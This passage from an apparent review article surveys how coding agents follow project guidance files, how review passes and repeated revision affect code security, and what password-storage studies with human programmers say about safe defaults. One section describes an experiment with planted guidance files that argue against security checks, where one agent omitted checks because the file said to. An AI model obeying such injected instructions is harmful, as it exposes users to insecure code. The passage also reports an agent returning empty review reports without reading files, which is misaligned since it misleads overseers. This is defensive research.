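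Security rules will often be of this kind. A rule requiring `SafeConstructor`, for example, would have been one for most of the models that built the YAML importer.

An agent with a high compliance rate for each rule can also break at least one rule in many runs. If it follows each rule 85.9% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all ten rules in a set of ten in only about 22% of runs. Real failures probably cluster on certain rules and tasks, which would make that figure higher, but a team that needs all ten of its security rules followed should still expect frequent violations.

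In Harness-IF, 77.1% of failures were omissions, in which the agent broke a rule that required an action or set a minimum. This is mainly because there were more such rules. Agents broke them only slightly more often (23.8%) than rules that forbade something or set a maximum (20.8%). Omissions are a problem for security because a missing check is rarely noticeable in normal use.

### Long sessions, unopened files and outdated rules

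People who work with agents often worry that agents become less likely to follow a rule as a session goes on. That would be a serious weakness, because an agent might write the risky line hours after reading the guidance file. The two large compliance studies can't show whether this happens, because Huang and colleagues recorded one verdict per rule for each run, and Voria and colleagues saw only the commits. To detect a decline, researchers would have to give an agent equivalent chances to follow the same rule early and late in a session, then compare the results.

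Long sessions create at least one plausible way for an agent to lose a rule. Some agents summarize the earlier conversation when they approach the limit of what the model can read. Qwen Code did this in the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues once it had used 60% of that space. If the summary omits a rule and the agent doesn't load the guidance file again, the model no longer has access to the rule.

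A rule may also never reach the model. Many projects keep their policies in files that agents don't load automatically, such as contributor guides. Voria and colleagues cite a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, with 106 issues and four agents, as evidence that agents sometimes don't follow documented project rules. The rules were about AI contributions, such as bans and disclosure requirements. The description doesn't show whether the agents read the policy and broke it or never opened it.

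Pointing an agent to guidance files can help. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) put topic files in the project folder and added a hint to the agent's instructions to consult them. Claude Code then read a few of them as needed. On one project, this reduced needless runs of a slow test suite more than loading the full guidance file did, though the comparison covered only a handful of tasks. The experiment didn't include a test without the hint, so it doesn't show how often agents look for such files on their own.

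The way one ordinary guidance file points to another can also affect whether an agent reads the rules. Zarzycki found 2,388 repositories with both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, and in 1,540 of them CLAUDE.md pointed to AGENTS.md. A symbolic link or an import loads the text automatically, but with a plain sentence such as "see AGENTS.md", the agent may have to open the file itself. Claude Code added direct support for AGENTS.md only in September 2026.

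Rules that reach the model can still be out of date. If a guidance file told agents to stay on SnakeYAML 1.x because an upgrade once broke the build, an agent that followed the rule would keep the old, unsafe default.

Direct evidence on outdated rules is scarce. Shanto and colleagues found that 40.4% of 448 files had only one recorded edit. They caution that this doesn't prove the files are stale, since a file may need no changes. Their data also comes from pull requests (proposed changes) submitted by coding agents, so it could miss edits that people made directly. Zarzycki used the files' own histories in popular repositories and found that 81.8% of projects had edited their instructions after creating them, though an edit to one line doesn't mean that anyone checked the rest.

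Keeping two guidance files makes this harder. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections, each pair covering the same topic in different guidance files from one repository. In 16.1% of the pairs, an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed. Dawarich, an open-source location tracker, instructs agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier in one file and with Biome in the other. Such differences can be deliberate, and half of the compared pairs applied to different parts of their projects. But if a team adds a security rule to only one of two files, agents that read only the other won't see it.

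### Effects on success and cost

Even guidance files with good rules add work, because the agent has to read and follow them. Gloaguen and colleagues measured this on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written guidance files. They ran Claude Code, Qwen Code and two versions of Codex once per task in each condition.

Files that the agents wrote themselves lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, which could easily be chance. They raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by developers raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 points, which could also be chance, and raised costs by about 19% averaged over the four agents.

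The extra cost came largely from the agents doing what the files asked. They ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Project overviews, which appear in most guidance files, didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini also searched for guidance files that were already in its input and reread them, sometimes more than once.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported nearly the opposite in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They ran Codex on 124 small changes from ten repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median amount of text the model wrote fell 16.6%. They didn't test whether the code was correct, and they inspected 50 results only to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt.

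| Study | Tasks | Share of tasks solved | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files | 438 | down 0.5 to 2 points, within chance | cost up 20% to 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | 138 | up 2.4 points, within chance | cost up about 19% |
| Lulla and colleagues | 124 | not measured | median time down 28.6% |
| Khatri | 17 | no measurable change | no general change |

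Differences in tasks and guidance files are a more likely reason for the first two studies' disagreement than the difference in agents, which Khatri suggests may explain it. The agents can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex, with a closely related model, and its costs rose. Lulla and colleagues allowed only changes of up to 100 lines and chose guidance files that described the project's structure and conventions. The two studies also measured different things. In Lulla and colleagues' experiment, the median total amount of text the agent read and wrote, which is closer to what a user pays for, rose by 1.3%.

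Khatri's own experiment shows how a guidance file might save time. One project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished about 23% sooner with it. The experiment involved only five tasks and the difference could be chance, but it makes sense that an agent benefits from being told a fact that takes a long time to discover. Most of the failures Khatri examined had another cause. In one, the agent needed to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. Nothing in the project's guidance file would have corrected that design.

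Khatri's experiment used at most 17 tasks, so it would often miss even a 30-point change in the success rate and adds little to the larger study by Gloaguen and colleagues. Neither study gives reason to expect that a general guidance file makes an agent better at solving tasks. None of the three studies tested the security of the code, so they could not have detected an improvement there. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere in the project. Under that advice, the file would include a rule about who may open a salary record but leave out a general request to write clean and secure code.

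### Files that discourage security checks

If agents follow guidance files, a bad file could make their code less safe. Santos de Moura and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum tested this with files that presented removing defensive checks as good engineering. An attacker could add such a file to a project through a proposed change, and a well-meaning developer might write something similar for the sake of speed.

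Researchers gave 36 tasks in C and C++ to Claude Code and to another agent, OpenCode, which they ran with two different models. Each setup attempted each task once without a guidance file, once with a mild version and once with a forceful one. A completion counted as secure if it compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw no longer did so.

The share of secure completions changed by between -8 and +6 percentage points, depending on the agent and the version. It rose in four of the six cases, although every file argued against security checks. The forceful files did not have a more consistent effect than the mild ones.

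Each of the 36 tasks is worth 2.8 points, so the largest drop amounts to three tasks. The researchers calculate that a change of fewer than six tasks, or about 17 points, could be chance. Models vary from one attempt to the next, and a single attempt per condition can't separate that variation from the file's effect. The researchers could compare 204 pairs of completions of the same task, one with a file and one without. In 30 pairs only one completion was secure, and in 15 of those it was the one without the file.

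That even split makes a large effect unlikely for these agents and tasks. If the files had routinely led agents to leave out necessary checks, the completions without a file should have done better. But a real drop of 10 percentage points would be fewer than four tasks in 36, and the experiment would probably have missed it. A drop of that size would matter a great deal to an attacker who can reach thousands of projects, or to a company whose agents write code all day.

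Individual cases are also hard to interpret. In one session, Claude Code wrote code that failed a security test its code had passed without the file. It explained in its final message that it had added no extra checks because the file's instructions called for none. The agent might also have failed on a second attempt without the file, so even a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the file caused the failure. In another session, DeepSeek's model identified the file as an attack, decided to disregard it and still wrote insecure code.

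The researchers also didn't test a file that asks for security checks, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would improve the code. In a larger study, they plan to run each task at least three times and add a harmless file as a control. The control would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having any file.

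## The case for an added review pass

Agents will break some rules however carefully people write them, so advocates of review want a check on the finished work. They argue that finding a flaw can be easier than avoiding one. An agent that writes 4,000 lines has to keep security in mind throughout while also getting the program to work. A reviewer can focus on security and needs only one successful hostile input to prove that a flaw exists. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* showed that agents often write defects that they are able to identify.

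A reviewer who didn't build the code also has less reason to share the builder's assumptions. Kimi-K3, for example, tested its YAML importer only with input from well-meaning users.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) takes this argument furthest, arguing that agents now review code well enough for teams to stop requiring human review. A person usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can also read the full file, the tests and the history of each function involved. It can then fix the problem, rerun the tests and do the same for the next change at any hour. Monperrus wants an independent agent to review the first agent's code, and would call in a person only when the reviewer flags uncertainty or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

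This position paper has no new experiments. Some of its main evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real projects. Those agents have an easier starting point than a reviewer, because someone has already noticed and described the bug.

### Who does the reviewing

The simplest review is to ask the agent to check its work in the same session. The agent can still see the specification and its own reasoning, which helps it understand the code but can also lead it to repeat the assumption that caused a mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failed reread of its importer was this kind of review.

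A new session with the same model starts without the earlier reasoning but has any gaps in knowledge that the first session had. A different model may have different gaps. A static analyzer, which checks code without running it, gives repeatable results, and a team can feed its reports back to the agent until it reports no more problems. But it finds only the patterns it was built to detect. A human reviewer may know things that aren't in the code, such as who may open a salary record, but reads slowly and costs far more.

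### The arithmetic of a review pass

Review can also make code worse, because an agent that acts on criticism edits the program again. Suppose a share *v* of programs is flawed before review. The review pass fixes a share *d* of the flawed programs and breaks a share *r* of the sound ones. Afterward, the flawed share is:

v(1 − d) + (1 − v)r

In an invented example, 40 of 100 programs are flawed, and a review pass fixes half of the flawed programs but breaks 5% of the sound ones. Twenty programs stay flawed and three sound ones become flawed, so the number of flawed programs falls from 40 to 23.

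The same review pass increases the share of flawed programs when few are flawed to start. If only 5% of programs are flawed, review fixes half of those but breaks 4.75% of all programs, so the flawed share rises to 7.25%. Review lowers the flawed share only when *v* is greater than r/(d + r), which is about 9.1% here. If *d* and *r* stay the same across passes, repeated review moves the flawed share toward 9.1%, whether it starts above or below that level.

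The value of *d* depends on the share of flaws the reviewer finds and the share of those the agent correctly repairs. If the reviewer finds 60% of the flaws and the agent correctly repairs five out of six of those, *d* is 50%. False alarms mainly affect *r*, because each one may lead the agent to change code that was fine.

Shared blind spots lower *d*. Suppose 24 of the 40 flawed programs contain a pattern that the model doesn't recognize as dangerous, and the other 16 contain slips that it could recognize on a second look. A reviewer using the same model might catch 12 of the slips and none of the dangerous patterns. That makes *d* 30%, and 31 programs end up flawed instead of 23.

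Monperrus proposes running several independent agents, possibly based on different models, and requiring all of them to approve. If two reviewers each fix half of the flawed programs and their misses are unrelated, together they fix 75%, but if they miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing. Each extra reviewer can also add false alarms.

### How many flaws reviewing agents find

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested three models on vulnerabilities from Airbnb's code. Outside researchers, hired testers and the company's engineers had found the vulnerabilities, and each had a known fix. In one test, the agent reviewed the pull request that had introduced the flaw. In the other, it audited the repository from just before the fix. The agents could read files, list folders and search filenames, but nobody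 told them whether the code contained a vulnerability. GPT-5.5 judged whether acting on an agent's findings would have substantially mitigated the known flaw.

| Reviewing model | Found in the pull request (40 cases) | Found in the repository (49 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

The pull request column is closer to what a review pass does, and even the best model there missed nearly half of the flaws. These flaws may be harder to find than average, since every one had already got past the company's checks. The models are also older than those in LSCBench. The ranking is uncertain because each model ran only once and GPT-5.5 judged the other models' findings as well as its own. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests is statistically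 significant.

How thoroughly an agent searched made a large difference. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 returned an empty report without opening a single file. These were mostly small changes, such as a one-line parameter edit or a new feature flag, where authorization flaws are easy to miss. The repository prompt listed files for the agents to audit and required them to trace where user input went. With that prompt, all three models made about twice as many tool calls.

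The study doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri knew only about the flaws that someone had reported, so an unmatched finding could be a mistake or a real vulnerability that nobody had noticed. When Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw in a repository, it still reported an average of five other problems, which a team would have to sort through. To limit such noise, the pull request prompt instructed agents to drop findings below 70% confidence and to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising a doubtful one. This probably leads to fewer false alarms on sound code but more missed flaws, as the agents reported nothing in 74% to 90% of the pull requests where they missed the flaw.

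The unsafe SnakeYAML call also appeared in this study. In three cases, GPT-5.5 read the file containing it and reported nothing, while Sonnet 4.6 reliably flagged it. A different model would have helped in those cases and might also have helped with the importer in LSCBench, where two of the six models wrote the safe call. In another case, both models detected code that bypassed an authorization check. Sonnet 4.6 described it as an unconventional coding approach, but GPT-5.5 found that anyone could use it to trigger a privileged operation on another user's behalf.

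All three models shared other blind spots. They consistently missed errors in business rules and resource limits, known vulnerabilities in outside packages, attacks that passed through many services, and fields that should have stayed internal. A reviewer can catch the last of these only by knowing which fields are confidential, which the code doesn't show. The Syft password leaked for a similar reason, and a general reminder did little for that type of flaw. A written list of confidential fields could therefore help the reviewer as much as the writer.

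Different models also tend to make the same kinds of mistakes when they write code. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) lists the ten most frequent weakness types for each of eight models on one benchmark. Together, the eight lists contain only 11 of the benchmark's 21 types. Some overlap was inevitable with so few types, but switching models does not guarantee a different set of weaknesses.

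### Whether the code improves after review

Finding a flaw is useful only if the agent then repairs it. Yan and colleagues tested repair separately by letting CodeQL, a static analyzer, do the finding. Each model wrote Python programs and then received feedback in one of three forms: CodeQL's raw message, an explanation of that message by GPT-4o, or an explanation by the model itself. These results show the range:

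| Model and benchmark | Flagged before | Raw message | Explained by GPT-4o | Explained by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SecurityEval | 41.3% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SecurityEval | 40.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o, CyberSecEval | 37.7% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| StarCoder2 15B, CyberSecEval | 43.6% | 30.8% | 37.7% | 29.6% |

GPT-4o reduced the number of its programs that were flagged on SecurityEval by about two thirds. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not improve on this measure with the first two kinds of feedback, and it did worse after explaining the problem to itself. Longer explanations also hurt some models on CyberSecEval, where a typical program had several flaws. Yan and colleagues suspect that weaker models make only some of the repairs on a long list.

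In one example, a program unpacked an archive into a folder without checking the filenames inside, so an attacker could name a file in a way that placed it somewhere else. CodeQL's message identified the line and said that users could influence the path. The model tidied the path and removed leading slashes, which looked like a fix but still let files with `..` in their names end up outside the folder. The model wrote a check that every file would stay inside the folder after it was given an explanation that described the attack and specified that check.

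These figures probably overstate the benefit of the repairs. CodeQL both provided the feedback and scored the result, so a change that avoided its patterns without fixing the flaw would count as a success. The study didn't test whether the programs still worked, and the models are now old.

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, addressed two of these problems by including tests that attack the running program and using newer models. Kadam also questioned whether a review pass is the best use of the extra model calls it requires, since a team could instead use them to write the program several times and keep the best version. In the "best of four" method, the model writes four versions, software discards any that fail the public tests, and an analyzer picks the one with the fewest problems.

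The table below gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Every method except the single attempt was allowed four calls. The first two result columns give the functional-and-secure rate on BaxBench, the web server benchmark. The last two give the share of programs with an analyzer warning on a separate set of Python tasks.

| Method | Works and is secure, Opus 5.5 | Works and is secure, gpt-oss-120b | Security warning, Opus 5.5 | Security warning, gpt-oss-120b |
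|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 58.5% | 26.4% | 42.7% | 44.9% |
| Self-review | 59.5% | 28.5% | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Reviewer in a separate context | 60.6% | 28.3% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Analyzer feedback loop | 61.5% | 30.5% | 13.8% | 16.1% |
| Best of four | 60.5% | 34.0% | 31.2% | 37.8% |

Self-review and the separate reviewer raised the functional-and-secure rate by 1 to 3.5 points across the four models that Kadam tested in depth. Each gain could be due to chance, but all eight were positive, so review probably helped a little. A fresh context made no clear difference. Best of four did better than both kinds of review on three of the models and about equally well on Opus 5.5. One advantage of best of four is that nobody edits the chosen program afterward, so an unnecessary correction can't break a sound version.

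The analyzer loop removed about two thirds of the warnings, far more than any other method here. On BaxBench, though, the differences between the loop and best of four could be due to chance on all four models. Much of what the loop fixes is evidently what the analyzer can detect. A team that judges its review pass by counting the same analyzer's warnings will therefore overestimate how much safer its code has become.

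*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger benefit from self-review. In its experiments, self-correction substantially improved the security of code written from vague or contradictory requests. Vague requests also led to more insecure code, and by the arithmetic above, a review pass can help more when more of the code is flawed.

Feedback works best when it is specific and the agent can reproduce the problem. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, agents repaired most of their vulnerabilities once they saw the failed security tests. Unlike a comment such as "improve the error handling", a failing test shows that the flaw is real, which reduces false alarms, and running it again shows whether the repair worked.

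### What happens when agents keep revising

Vague requests to improve code can do damage, especially when repeated. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten short C and Java programs that analyzers and experts had found free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o then revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, without human review between revisions. Because the starting code was sound, the experiment measures only the harm from revision, which is *r* in the arithmetic above.

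| What the prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities found over 100 revisions |
|---|---|
| New features | 158 |
| Better performance | 124 |
| "Please improve this code to make it better" | 67 |
| A security review and improvements | 38 |

The average revision had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. In one series, GPT-4o removed a bounds check to make a memory function faster. By the seventh round, it had written its own memory manager, which used memory after releasing it. Shukla and colleagues highlight a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The starting programs had none, so that percentage must use a later revision as its baseline, which makes it harder to interpret than the average counts.

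The security prompt, the closest to a review pass, did the least harm but still introduced 38 new vulnerabilities into ten sound programs. GPT-4o replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions, added layers of encryption that didn't fit together, and used outdated methods. It was told to improve the code every time, even when there was nothing to fix. A review pass that can end with "no changes needed" should do less damage, and most teams wouldn't run ten rounds.

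*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in a larger experiment. After ten rounds of revision by GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 programs had more vulnerabilities than they started with. When the prompts asked for stronger security, the figure was still 28.6%.

Chen and colleagues found that hidden damage became more common, rising from 12.5% to 20.8%, when they ran a static analyzer after each round and rejected any revision that added a warning. Hidden damage occurs when a revision removes or weakens a protection without triggering the analyzer. For example, an agent that tidies up LocalAI's file-reading function might delete the check that keeps it inside the models folder. The analyzer would miss this because the remaining code looks ordinary and contains nothing for it to match. That doesn't explain why the damage increased. Perhaps each rejection led the agent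 to rewrite more of the program.

Chen and colleagues then built a system that lists a program's protections before each revision, such as functions that validate input or check permissions. Its software rejects any revision that removes one of them, fails a test, adds a warning or changes the program's length too much. Hidden damage fell to 2.1%. However, the researchers were testing their own design, and the system can only protect checks that already exist, so it wouldn't have helped Kimi-K3, whose importer had none.

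### When people review what agents write

Human code review was under strain before agents arrived. According to research that Monperrus cites, developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review and often wait more than a day for a response. Monperrus also cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews mostly don't catch deep logic errors, though they help people learn from one another and keep code easy to maintain.

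Agents add to reviewers' workload. If agents triple the number of changes and reviewers' hours stay the same, each change either gets a third of the attention or waits in a growing queue. Monperrus expects people to respond by approving code because it looks right and passes its tests, both of which were true of Kimi-K3's importer.

People may also trust an agent's work too much. Kadam cites a user study by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study tested people writing code, but the same overconfidence would make them worse reviewers.

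Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, offer some evidence of how much attention changes receive in practice. They studied 2,870 pull requests that added or edited guidance files and similar instructions for agents, about a third of which had declared or visible AI involvement. In 71.9% of them, nobody made a substantive comment on the instructions. Most of these pull requests also changed other files, which needed the reviewer's attention too. The sample left out pull requests with no comments from anyone but the author, so the true share is probably higher.

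Yang and colleagues' results are also evidence against replacing human reviewers with agents, at least for this kind of file. They collected 1,962 valid concerns from past reviews and ran three agents on the same changes with the full repository available. The agents raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns. In the past reviews, AI reviewers commented on surface structure more often than people did (19.0% of their concerns against 2.8%), while people more often questioned whether a file was complete and factually correct (24.6% against 5.4%). One factual error was a rule that required agents to build with a version of the Go language that didn't exist yet. The three agents may have raised other valid points that weren't counted, and they would probably do better on code, which they can run and test.

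Monperrus would still send high-risk changes to a person, along with any that the reviewing agent flags as uncertain. That depends on the agent flagging uncertainty when it should. When Opus 4.7 returned an empty report without opening a file, it flagged no uncertainty that would have sent the change to a person.

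## The case for safer defaults: evidence from human programmers

People who favor safer defaults expect both the writer and the reviewer to miss some mistakes. They want the library or framework to rule out those mistakes, so that safety depends less on anyone's attention.

Wurster and van Oorschot (2008) stated this position bluntly in *The Developer is the Enemy*. The title means that library designers should anticipate how programmers will misuse their libraries, just as security engineers anticipate attacks. Most programmers build applications from libraries that other people wrote. Their security skills vary, their employers rarely judge them on security, and many would rather build new features than test old ones. Wurster and van Oorschot thought it unrealistic to turn them all into security experts. But a popular library has few authors and many users, so an expert who improves it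 protects programs written by people who never think about security.

The main historical example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. Researchers had built many tools to detect overflows, but few programmers used them. Operating systems then began to block the execution of code in data memory and to load programs at unpredictable addresses. These changes made overflows in many programs harder to exploit, and most programmers didn't have to do anything. Some software that generates code while it runs stopped working, and its developers had to request executable memory explicitly.

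Usability researchers had argued for years that designers should build systems people can use safely, rather than blame ordinary people for choosing weak passwords. In *Developers Are Users Too*, Matthew Green and Matthew Smith extended this argument to programmers, who are also usually not security experts and are busy with some other task. On this view, if many competent programmers misuse a cryptographic library in the same way, its designers should change the library.

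Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, explains in *Safe Coding* (2025) why being careful is often not enough. Many common programming constructs have a safety precondition, a condition that must be true for their use to be safe. SnakeYAML's old `load` call was safe only if the text came from a trusted source, but a programmer couldn't see that from the call itself. Checking such a condition can mean tracing data through an entire program. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), Kern therefore wants languages, libraries, build tools and production systems to take over this responsibility from programmers.

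Such a shift would suit human programmers who know a defense but don't notice when they need it, like the agents that Guo and colleagues tested.

### Forty students and a registration page

The closest human parallel to the experiments with agents is a series of studies on password storage, which began at the University of Bonn. If a website stores passwords as plain text, anyone who steals its database can read them all. The website should store the output of a hash function, a calculation that is easy to run but hard to reverse. Before hashing, it should add a random value called a salt to each password, so that identical passwords give different results and attackers can't look up the passwords in a prepared table. A good method also repeats the calculation many times to slow down guessing.

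In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 40 computer science students up to eight hours to build the registration feature of a social network in Java. They told half the students to store passwords securely and the other half that the study was about the usability of programming interfaces.

The researchers also varied the framework. Half of each group used Spring, which includes functions for hashing passwords with a salt and many repetitions. The other half used JavaServer Faces (JSF) and had to assemble those steps themselves. Spring's functions were optional, so students had to think of using them or find them.

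The researchers counted a solution as secure if it used any hash function at all, which is a low bar. They later repeated the JSF half of the experiment with freelancers:

| Participants | Framework | Secure, not asked | Secure, asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | JSF, no built-in help | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Students | Spring, optional help | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Freelancers | JSF, no built-in help | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |

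Among the students, the instruction alone raised the number of secure solutions from none to five in ten. Spring alone made no difference, because students who weren't asked for security didn't use its password functions successfully. With both, seven in ten solutions were secure, but with groups this small, the difference between five and seven could easily be due to chance.

Only two of the 20 students who received no instruction attempted secure storage, and both gave up, while 14 of the 20 who received the instruction made an attempt. Asked afterward, eight of the uninstructed students said they hadn't known that hashing and salting mattered. Others said they had put working features first or that security wasn't part of the task.

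The framework mattered more for quality. The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7 for its hash function, salt and number of repetitions. Every secure Spring solution scored 6, while secure JSF solutions ranged from 2 to 6. The trend was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, but it makes sense, because the instruction got students to attempt security and Spring's built-in settings spared them several choices they could get wrong.

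All 12 students with secure solutions had copied code from websites. They therefore got Spring's good settings through other people's examples, and three students who found outdated or weak examples scored lower. One of them copied code from a function that took a salt as input. The example didn't show how to generate the salt, and the student left it out.

### Freelancers and company developers

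Many of the students said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up that had lost its developer and hiring 43 freelancers to finish the registration page. The table leaves out one freelancer who suspected the job was a study.

The freelancers behaved much like the students. Of the 21 who were not told to make their solution secure, 17 first submitted an insecure one. Paying freelancers €200 instead of €100 made no statistically significant difference, although more of the better-paid freelancers submitted secure solutions. Several said that the client should have asked for security. One, who had used plain text, asked for another €20 to fix it.

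Instructions did not guarantee good work either. Of the 13 instructed freelancers with secure first submissions, five had used MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt. Only five matched the Spring students' score of 6. Others used Base64, which only rewrites text in a different alphabet, so anyone can reverse it. One freelancer defended it as "very tough to decrypt".

When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for a secure version, as a client might after a brief review. Of the 18 freelancers who received this request, 12 then hashed the passwords. The other six used Base64 or reversible encryption, which the supposed client accepted because the stored text looked scrambled. The request helped most of the freelancers, but the reviewer needed to know enough to reject a bad fix.

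*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) compared 36 company developers with the earlier groups of students and freelancers. The company developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings than either group. But they too did better, by a statistically significant margin, when they were told to store passwords securely and when they used Spring rather than JSF.

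These developers knew they were in a study, which might have made them more or less careful. To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith repeated the freelancer study without pretending to be a company, and found no significant effect of the deception (*Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, 2022).

*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) examined whether a less direct form of instruction, having developers write a specification, would get them to think about password security. It did not reliably do so. Only 38% remembered to hash the passwords, and 14% to salt them.

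### Optional help and automatic help

Taken at face value, the student experiment favors written instructions. Of the 20 students given a one-sentence instruction, 12 wrote secure solutions, compared with none of the ten who used a framework with password functions but didn't get the instruction. A programmer who doesn't know about a danger has no reason to search for the remedy, even if the library includes one.

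However, Spring's password functions were not a safe default, because passwords were stored in plain text unless the programmer used them. A safe default would hash the password whenever a program saved a new user, unless the programmer opted out. None of the Bonn experiments included a framework that did this, so they can't show how well one would have worked.

Other evidence suggests that automatic help works much better than optional help. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an analysis by Finifter and Wagner of nine versions of one web application, written by different teams. The frameworks' automatic security features were effective at preventing vulnerabilities. Many of the frameworks also offered optional password functions, but the teams almost never used them.

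Salting followed a similar pattern among the freelancers. Seven ended up using bcrypt, a password-hashing function that adds a random salt automatically, so all seven had a salt. Another five used PBKDF2, which takes a salt as an input, and all five supplied one, although one freelancer used the same value for every user. Of the 17 who used other hash functions, which work without a salt, only three added one. The freelancers chose these functions themselves, and those who chose bcrypt may have known more to begin with. But some of them had first submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, so expertise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

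Safe functions also have to be easy to access. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, repeated the password task with programmers who could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The data are from 2023 and 2024, when assistants were much weaker than current agents. In a laboratory study, ChatGPT suggested to two students that they use bcrypt, which required an outside library. One preferred to avoid outside libraries and the other had trouble importing this one. Both asked for a method that needed only standard Java, and ChatGPT gave them versions that used SHA-256, one of them without a salt. SHA-256 is a fast general-purpose hash function, which makes it a poor choice for passwords.

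Yardim and colleagues also ran the task with 80 freelancers, and the instruction still mattered. Of the 40 who were not asked for security, 32 first submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, compared with 9 of the 40 who were asked. Of those who were asked, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely anyway. These assurances are hard to trust, because only 6 of the 40 who were not asked did so at the first attempt.

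### Simpler cryptographic libraries

In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues tested whether a simpler interface leads to safer code. They recruited 256 Python developers from GitHub, assigned each to one of five cryptographic libraries, and asked them to complete common tasks such as encrypting data.

Some of the libraries left many decisions to the programmer, including the algorithm, the key length and how to combine encrypted blocks. Others were designed for simplicity and had most of these choices built in. The simpler designs prevented insecure choices, as their designers had hoped, because a programmer can't pick a weak algorithm the library doesn't offer.

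But simplicity wasn't enough. Some simplified libraries had poor documentation, few examples or no secure way to store a key, so developers struggled to complete the tasks and had to work out the missing parts themselves. For most of the libraries, less than 80% of the solutions were secure.

Good documentation and examples helped developers get complicated libraries to work, but did not make up for the harm that complexity did to security. This suggests that changing the interface is better than explaining it better. Still, a simple interface protects only the steps it covers, and its users need examples for the rest.

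In about 20% of the working solutions, developers believed their code was secure when it wasn't. Those developers would have had no reason to ask for a review or look for a better library.

### A warning at the moment of the mistake

Written advice can work much better when software delivers it at the right time. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues modified a cryptographic library to display a warning when a program made an insecure call. The warning explained the problem and, where possible, suggested replacement code. The experiment had 53 participants, and Naiakshina and colleagues report that 73% of those who received the advice improved their insecure code.

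This warning avoids the main weakness of a general reminder, because programmers don't have to work out whether the rule applies or already know the defense. The library has detected the insecure call, and the warning shows them replacement code. The library's developers write the advice once for everyone who uses it. Warnings to ordinary computer users have a more mixed record, but those users often can't tell whether the danger is real, while a programmer can paste in the replacement code.

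About a quarter of the warned participants left their code insecure, and the sample was small. Wurster and van Oorschot had proposed a stricter version, in which programmers can't switch a warning off and have to fix or document its cause. A default that blocks the insecure call is stricter still. But a library can only warn about calls it recognizes as insecure, so it would not have warned the Bonn students who stored plain text without calling any security function.

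### Google's safe types

Laboratory studies can't show whether safer interfaces keep working for years in large products. The best-known field evidence comes from Google, where Kern and colleagues redesigned the interfaces behind two common web attacks.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker submits text containing a small program, perhaps as a blog comment, and the site sends it to other visitors' browsers, which run it. The usual defense is to escape the text, which means replacing characters that have a special meaning in a web page. An ordinary page-building function accepts any text, so each programmer who calls it has to know where the text came from and whether someone has already escaped it.

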